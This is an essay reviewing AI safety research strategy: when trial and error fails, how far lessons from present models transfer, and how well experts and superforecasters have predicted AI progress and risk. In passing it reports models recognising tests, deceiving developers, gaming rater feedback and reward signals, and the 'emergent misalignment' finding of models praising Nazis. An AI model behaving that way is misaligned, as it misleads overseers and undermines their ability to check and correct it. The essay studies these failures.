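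A critic in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought that planning for impact could steer people away from breakthroughs, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The paper's team accepts that this might be true and disagrees internally about how much undirected research to do, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. Another critic, who had left interpretability off a 2021 list of open safety problems, called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". If so, at least one person's judgement did better than years of experiments, though it is hard to know how many equally confident sceptics were wrong about other methods.

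The team's experience supports only the narrower claim that quick feedback improves judgement when it is about things researchers want to be able to do. The team had precise reconstruction scores throughout but learned little from them, and made progress when it got feedback on things it wanted to be able to do. It is too early to say that the new approach is better, since the evidence so far is mostly the team's own account.

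### Worlds where iteration fails

Adam Shimi lists safe trial and error among the assumptions that alignment researchers may have to give up. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if developers can see problems and keep fixing them. He concludes that if AI kills everyone, it will probably be because trial and error failed, so people who want to reduce this risk should mostly work on cases where it fails.

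Relying on experiments with quick feedback could fail because AI suddenly becomes far more capable, or because a model deceives its developers. Wentworth is more interested in ordinary failures. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience gets worse. Wentworth thinks developers do the same thing when they train a model on people's ratings of its behaviour. The training fixes some problems but also favours whatever the raters tend to overlook, even if the model isn't clever enough to hide anything.

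People may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody asks whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. Running more tests of the generator would not prompt anyone to ask. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harms became clear only after decades of widespread use. For some goals, it is hard to test whether they have been met. Wentworth, borrowing an example from Paul Christiano, points out that you can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should.

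Wentworth is probably right that most of the danger lies where trial and error fails, but that doesn't mean most of the work should go there. Suppose there is a 60% chance that trial and error works, leaving a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a 40% chance that it fails, leaving an 80% risk. The second case contributes 32 of the 35 percentage points of overall risk. But halving the risk in the first case would remove 1.5 points, about as much as cutting the risk in the second by a twentieth. Someone who has no good way to make progress without feedback might do more good in the first case, since trial and error works only if somebody runs the trials and notices the errors.

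Another critic objected that treating iteration as either working or failing is misleading, because people can often restate a problem to get more feedback on it. For example, researchers cannot yet test whether a superhuman AI reports what it knows, but in Christiano's game of builder and breaker, they can propose a method for getting it to do so and find a counterexample within hours.

Max Harms, who works on making AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, replied to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines extremely careful developers who start with a roughly human-level AI that is mostly corrigible and try to improve it step by step. Harms gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the effort, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that people's confusion about what they want does. If these are independent,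 the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms agrees with Wentworth that the plan would probably fail and that trying it with a superintelligence would be reckless, but they disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it will fail.

Harms compares the developers to a teacher who cannot see whether a student understands algebra. The teacher can set harder problems, leave the room, or ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth answered that this rarely works in practice. He argued that people who measure a convenient substitute usually misunderstand how it relates to what they care about, so they are about as likely to change their minds in the wrong direction as in the right one. He thinks they should ignore the substitute.

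Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of Wentworth's worry, since its test score became perfect while the problem remained. But the researchers discovered this by studying the model more closely, and they would have known less if they had ignored their measurements. The model also sometimes wrote out its suspicions, which a later model might not do.

### Do lessons from present models carry forward?

Raymond Arnold, who designs forum software and runs workshops on clear thinking, cares as much about feedback as Nanda does. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) he calls feedback loops "the most important thing ever". But he complains that the loops available for training people to think are either very long and noisy, or short and reliable but only loosely related to what matters. He sees a similar dispute in alignment, where researchers disagree about how much quick feedback from present systems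 can teach them about something that has never happened. A reader added that feedback works best in engineering, where people know what they are aiming for, and that early sciences often lack such a target.

Arnold later applied this worry to Anthropic. He thinks researchers already have many biases towards replacing alignment with an easier problem, and that language models make this worse. He had noticed himself drifting towards the kinds of problem language models are good at solving. An irrelevant test can be worse than no test. In the earlier example, if the two-day trial passed a quarter of good and bad ideas alike, the researcher would get results far more often but find a good idea only every 190 days, compared with 150 without the trial.

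Arnold expects that making far superhuman AI safe will require extremely precise reasoning about abstract concepts, which might take decades. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, suggested a smaller first step, in which an AI with an IQ of 150 might help people align one with an IQ of 155. That AI might help with the next, and so on until AI was capable enough to help end the most dangerous period. Arnold found this fairly reasonable but still worried that the process would break down. He also admitted he did not know what the right experiments would be, so researchers can learn little from his warning about how to tell useful feedback from feedback that is merely tempting.

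The value of experiments on current systems depends heavily on how closely future systems resemble them. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence about current language models. But he expects future AIs to be different, and he considers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, more dangerous than the training on text that gives language models most of their knowledge. Google DeepMind expects that if truly dangerous systems arrive soon, the first ones will be fairly similar to current models. It admits that anyone who expects something wildly different has less reason to be excited about almost any experimental safety work.

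Lessons about methods may last longer than lessons about particular models. The team mainly wants to find out which methods for investigating models work, and whether they beat simpler ones. It does not expect most of what it learns about a current model to be directly useful later.

Current models also show failures that used to be hypothetical. They sometimes recognise tests, deceive people or exploit flaws in how developers reward them. Nanda's team found some awareness of being tested in the records of Gemini 3 Pro's training. People had theorised about this awareness for years but had observed only minor cases before 2025. The theorists deserve credit for predicting it, but researchers needed experiments to measure its effect on a real model and to find that subtracting one set of activations would partly undo it.

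Theory has led to worse predictions in other cases, such as those about local minima and Yudkowsky's belief that generative adversarial networks could not have worked on the first try. Experimenters make bad predictions too, but they can find out sooner that they were wrong. One of Yudkowsky's critics accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something useful from earlier failures.

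Some problems do not yet have a good proxy task. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and Google DeepMind considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models. But it is too unsure what they will look like to study the problem productively now, and in such cases it usually recommends waiting until models are more capable. Waiting makes sense if researchers will have time to experiment on those models before anyone depends on them. Otherwise, this is one of the problems Wentworth thinks people should already be working on.

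## How well have experts foreseen AI progress and experimental results?

Supporters of scored forecasting think people can predict AI progress well enough to plan around it, while more experimentally minded researchers expect even next month's results to surprise them. Several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI since late 2024, and many of the outcomes are now known. Forecasters can be wrong about the direction of a change, its size, or how confident they should be. Someone who expected slow progress and saw fast progress was wrong about the size of the change, but was overconfident only if they had nearly ruled out fast progress.

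### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, analysed the results. Most of the forecasters (73%) said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These views are common among AI safety researchers, so the survey is a fairly good test of how people in the field forecast.

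Forecasters could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained it.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts set the score of 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
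| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

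The median forecaster got the direction right every time. On the five benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), the largest miss was 20 percentage points.

The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered later. Forecasts made after the announcement were also generally higher on the other questions, according to AI Digest's May 2025 update, *AI 2025 Forecasts*. The smaller group of 15 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overreacted much more. Their median was 65.7%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%, well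 above the outcome.

Epoch AI's analyst had made the same mistake and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that could solve both kinds would score 75%. But the order of difficulty is different for models than for people, and models can sometimes guess an answer using an informal argument that falls short of a solution.

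A few dozen people explained their forecasts. On Cybench, many remarked that the test was hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Some also thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected rapid progress because companies were competing on that benchmark and scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. The median forecast was too high, though Epoch AI finds those reasons sound and is puzzled that the score did not get closer to 90%.

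The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by a factor of 1.9. Some forecasters may have predicted total sales for 2025 instead of annualised revenue, which is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, since nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. A bigger problem was that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster reached $16 billion by multiplying the outdated figure by 3.4, the same multiplier applied to the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

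People also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for models' ability to act autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster, but the one with the worst score was the most important for safety.

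Many forecasters argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of biological threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI would also raise a model's risk rating if it gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and the forecasters did not expect that. They reasoned carefully about one route to a higher rating but underestimated the other, which is one of the mistakes in Yudkowsky's multiple stage fallacy.

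The forecasters were not generally overconfident. Across the seven questions in the table, they gave about 900 valid 80% intervals, and about 77% of them contained the outcome. But this is much weaker evidence of calibration than 900 separate events would provide, because the intervals concern only seven outcomes. If one company had released a much better model in December, hundreds of intervals would have missed together.

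### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more senior. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares forecasts of AI progress, including Todd's own, with what happened. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median expert had given only a 25% chance that it would exceed 93% by the end of 2030.

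The median expert's forecast for 2027 was low even compared with a straight-line projection. The best score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 points a month, and at that rate it would reach about 77% by the end of 2027. The median expert was therefore predicting a marked slowdown. Some experts said they expected one, including one who wrote that the fastest progress was over and the curve was flattening. Others thought that there was too little good mathematical data to train on, or that companies would lose interest in the benchmark.

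The scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the group corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems these forecasts covered. If all the faulty problems had been impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 57% in 2025, and the models that scored 40.7% would have solved about 71% of the sound problems. That assumption is extreme, but part of the rise to 94% probably came from repairing the test. The faulty problems also make the AI Digest forecast look less impressive, because the forecasters correctly predicted a score that may have understated what models could do.

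Experts have underestimated progress on other tests too. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so the forecast for 2030 was probably too low, but the score gives only a rough idea of how far progress had gone. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which is less likely to be due to luck.

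METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI model's success rate falls below 80%. In April and May 2026, experts expected the best figure to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year (superforecasters said 3.5), doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while people were still answering. That left only a tenth of the expected growth for the remaining seven months, though the forecast was not yet wrong.

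Superforecasters have not done better than the experts. In the panel's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute found their forecasts statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of comparisons. Where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the companies had $100 billion by July. Superforecasters also underestimated benchmark scores more than domain experts did in the Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The public expected even less progress, predicting a score of 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the experts predicted 75%.

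These misses are not independent, so they are weaker evidence that experts are bad at forecasting AI than they might seem. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low mostly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often split the difference between the fast trend and the slow one. Anyone who made this misjudgement would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time, so a list of ten such errors may contain only one or two separate mistakes.

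The panel is slowly revising its forecasts upwards. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Institute asked people how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed. If a panel expects to keep revising upwards, Carlsmith's reasoning about predictable updating implies that it should raise its forecast now.

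### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters made their worst errors about mathematical research. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that AI Impacts published in 2026. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. He means problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

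The expert panel was less sceptical. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's second survey, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium problems. The forecast of 10% by 2027 therefore has a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible.

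A median of 2054 means that the typical researcher thought there was an even chance of it happening within about 30 years, which leaves some chance of it happening by 2026. A single event also can't prove a 10% forecast wrong. The case against the forecasters is stronger because progress in mathematics had also exceeded their forecasts on FrontierMath. But it is hard to say what the right probability would have been in 2025, and someone who had confidently said 90% might just have been lucky.

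Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls this "woefully off". He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. The worry was reasonable, and benchmark experts are often right that test scores exaggerate practical ability. One mathematician on the panel doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it required creativity that language patterns could not supply. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthroughs in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

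Mathematicians seem to have been as surprised as AI researchers. After OpenAI announced solutions to many open problems in October 2026, the blog Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique from his own papers in the solutions to two very different problems. People who had expected the results had less reason to write in, so we can't tell from the collection how common the surprise was. Still, Sauer knew the technique as well as anyone and had not foreseen that it could be used this way.

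### Predicting the results of experiments

Forecasting a benchmark usually means judging how fast scores will rise, given their past trend. Safety researchers more often have to guess what a new experiment will show, and they may have no trend to extrapolate from.

In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, while economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

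The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and doing the work did not correct them. Afterward they still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. They had spent months getting what felt like feedback, but they never saw the same task done both with and without AI, so they could learn of their mistake only from METR's comparison. Researchers who trust quick experiments face the same risk, because they can run many of them and learn nothing if the comparison is missing.

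The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from 2% to 39% longer, and it tested early 2025 tools on experts who needed little help. METR began a larger trial later that year and described its early results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now seemed to need about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The speedup that experts had wrongly predicted in early 2025 may therefore have been real a year later.

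Safety researchers were also badly surprised in early 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and some praised Nazis. Before publishing this finding, which they called "emergent misalignment", Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

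Mixing real results with invented ones was a good precaution, because people who already know how an experiment turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. But the respondents rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Betley and colleagues also ran the survey because they had found something strange. Researchers rarely survey their colleagues before publishing a result that everyone expected, so the cases on record probably make experts look worse at prediction than they are.

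In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took results from many published papers and tested whether people could predict them. They showed people two research ideas, such as two ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A language model trained to make these predictions was right 64.4% of the time, though ordinary language models did no better than chance on the full set of questions.

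The experts answered only 45 questions between them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The task was also harder than the choices researchers usually face, because both ideas had been good enough to appear in a paper. An experienced researcher may be much better at recognising hopeless ideas than at ranking two plausible ones. But even if the true accuracy is 63%, research taste is a weak guide for choosing between good ideas, and people with excellent taste would still benefit from following Nanda's advice to test ideas with little effort.

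### Which errors recur?

Forecasters have repeatedly ignored a trend because they could think of a reason it might stop, as with Cybench and the expert panel's forecasts for FrontierMath in 2027. The reasons were often sensible, but forecasters seldom asked how often similar ones had stopped earlier trends.

Todd also blames himself for not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. A score cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100%, so forecasters often use the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) instead. If the log-odds rise steadily, the score follows the logistic curve that Yudkowsky's character Coral used for a project's chance of success. Suppose a score has gone from 2.5% to 5% to 10% in successive half-years. A forecaster who adds five points every six months will predict 25% 18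 months later, while one who doubles the odds every six months will predict 47%.

Extrapolating trends can also fail badly. Scores on FrontierMath rose from about 1% to 19% in the ten months to April 2025. Extending the log-odds at that rate gives more than 75% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 40.7%. A straight line gives about 34%, which is much closer. By September 2026, however, the straight line had reached only about 50%, while the actual score was 94%. Each rule was closer on one of the two dates, so forecasters would have done better to treat the gap between them as a sign of how unsure to be than to choose one.

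People have also found real-world effects harder to predict than benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, fewer intervals contained the outcome for revenue than for any other question. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) makes a similar comparison for "What 2026 Looks Like", a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. Nardo adds that politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI turns out, so a good record of predicting capabilities may soon be less useful.

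These errors run in both directions. People underestimated revenue and the risk that AI would help with biological weapons, but overestimated public concern about AI and how much it would help METR's developers. Most of Todd's fellow forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. The same people can also err in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress, "AI 2027", and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But Todd notes that they had expected the leading AI company to have $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

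In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its members came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench and public concern, and worst on benchmarks where they had overestimated progress.

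Forecasters can fairly claim to predict the direction of AI progress and, a year ahead, the rough size of changes on established benchmarks. Those who trust experiments over forecasts are right about new kinds of result, although the evidence for this comes from a few small studies. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to ask the same people for probabilities on both next year's benchmarks and the outcomes of, say, a hundred safety experiments. The experiments would be ones that other teams had planned but not yet run, so that the sample didn't favour surprising results. The organisers could then compare the benchmark forecasts with a straight line and a steady rise in log-odds, and the experiment forecasts with a coin toss. If researchers beat the simple rules on benchmarks but not the coin on experiments, they should use forecasts to decide how soon they need an answer to a safety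 question, and run experiments to get that answer.

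## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whom to trust on catastrophes?

Supporters of scored forecasting trust people with good records, but nearly all such records cover questions that resolved within a year or two. Advocates of a security mindset would rather trust someone who has found real flaws in other people's systems. Researchers who rely on quick experiments think feedback mostly improves judgement about the subject of that feedback. If a good short-range record identifies good judges of distant risks, a safety researcher who has no time to study a danger can adopt those people's estimates. Otherwise, the researcher needs another way to decide whom to believe.

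Some people already defer to forecasters, at least partly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the forecasts from one tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of a biological catastrophe, while accepting that they may be wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 33% to 20–25% because of the same tournament's results, although he had a low opinion of the sceptics' arguments (*The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten).

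### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. The organisers knew that the subject was poorly suited to tournaments. A few months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that near-term events that can stand in for long-run ones are hard to find.

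Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, explained how it worked in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked everyone to revise again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words.

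The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone forecast the chances of catastrophe and extinction by several dates up to 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000.

Forecasters cannot be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers paid for arguments that persuaded other participants, for accuracy on nearer events, and for correctly guessing what other participants would forecast, which is called reciprocal scoring. If careful thought tends to bring everyone closer to the truth, the best way to guess other people's careful answers is to work out a careful answer yourself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this helps with AI, because they think there is too little evidence for extra effort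 to bring anyone closer to the truth. They add that participants in any future tournament could copy the published medians from this one.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are those who specialise in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
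| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups gave almost the same estimate for extinction from natural causes, where they could use the historical record, so the experts did not give higher estimates for every risk.

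The experts and superforecasters also differed little on whether very capable AI would arrive. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. When the organisers asked the superforecasters after the tournament to suppose that AI with general human-level abilities would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after such systems existed.

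Debate hardly changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that this was true even of the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

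The tournament's format may partly explain this. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that with 59 questions, participants had too little time for the few that mattered. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. Another participant remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the details of the question by then.

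The participants were also unusual members of their professions. According to comments on the Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the risks were not real, so the superforecasters who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Nobody knows what either group's median would have been without this selection.

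### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in all, apparently because many of the original 59 had several parts. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

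Across the olympiad and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave 24.6%. Someone who looked only at these questions might trust the experts about extinction too.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On these questions, experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The results may reflect general expectations about technology more than forecasting skill.

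Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. A person can therefore score well on such questions by expecting the world to carry on as before, which does not help them recognise when it is about to change.

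The Institute also tested whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the others.

This result is easy to overstate. Thirty-eight questions, several of them about the same fast progress in AI, give a noisy measure of anyone's skill, and noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Nearly all the participants were also good forecasters by ordinary standards, and a narrow range of skill can hide a correlation. Among professional basketball players, for example, height might have little connection to points scored, although it helps people become professionals. A strong correlation would not have proved much either. If the best near-term forecasters had all given extinction a 0.1% chance, we could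 trust that estimate only by assuming that their skill extends to extinction.

### Why rare events defeat scoring

The obvious way to test that assumption is to score people on rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 independent questions, each about a different disaster. One gives every disaster a 0.1% chance and the other gives every disaster 1%. The chance that none of them happens, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, is about 90% if the true probability p of each is 0.1%, and about 37% if it is 1%. No disasters is therefore the most likely result if the first forecaster is right, and very nearly the most likely if the second is. If we initially thought the two equally likely to be right, seeing no disasters should make us about 71% confident in the forecaster who said 0.1%. That is some evidence, but few people would rely on it heavily. It would take about 330 such questions without a disaster to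 favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

The difference is even harder to see in Brier scores when forecasters also answer ordinary questions. If none of the 100 disasters happens, the total penalty for the forecaster who said 1% is only about 0.01 larger than the other's. Saying 70% instead of 72% for a single ordinary event that then happens raises the total penalty by slightly more than this.

Forecasts of extinction can be tested only once. Scott Alexander asks who will have been right if people are still alive in 2100, the experts who gave extinction from AI a 3% chance or the superforecasters who gave it 0.38%. Both groups thought survival very likely, so someone who began by trusting them equally should then raise their trust in the superforecasters only from 50% to 50.7%.

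Some researchers prefer the logarithmic score, which is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% has a logarithmic score of 4.6 and one who gave it 0.1% has 6.9, while their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998). The logarithmic score therefore penalizes forecasters much more than the Brier score does for dismissing something that happens. But this penalty applies only if the disaster happens, so the score does little to identify people who exaggerate the risk.

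Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly right that this asymmetry encourages unsure forecasters to report the top of their range. If a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, reporting the average, about 0.5%, gives the best expected logarithmic score. That is about half the top of the range, but 50 times the bottom. A forecaster who is very unsure about a tiny risk should therefore often report a fairly high number, and readers may not realise that most of it comes from the forecaster's uncertainty.

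### Forecasts over 25 years

Researchers can at least study whether forecasting skill lasts over longer periods. Little evidence exists, partly because old forecasts are hard to score. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. One forecast in the review, made in 1980, was that the world's population would grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. The real figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast included no probability or margin of error, so readers have to decide whether it was close enough. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask*, concludes from the review that nobody knows whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasting.

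Muehlhauser also considered how quickly superforecasters' accuracy would fall on questions about the more distant future. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, he suggests that their results in short-range tournaments are at least compatible with accuracy falling "fairly slowly". A former prediction-market trader replied that the rate depends entirely on the subject. The trader could be almost certain that the Sun would exist in ten years, but would have no idea how a coin tossed then would land.

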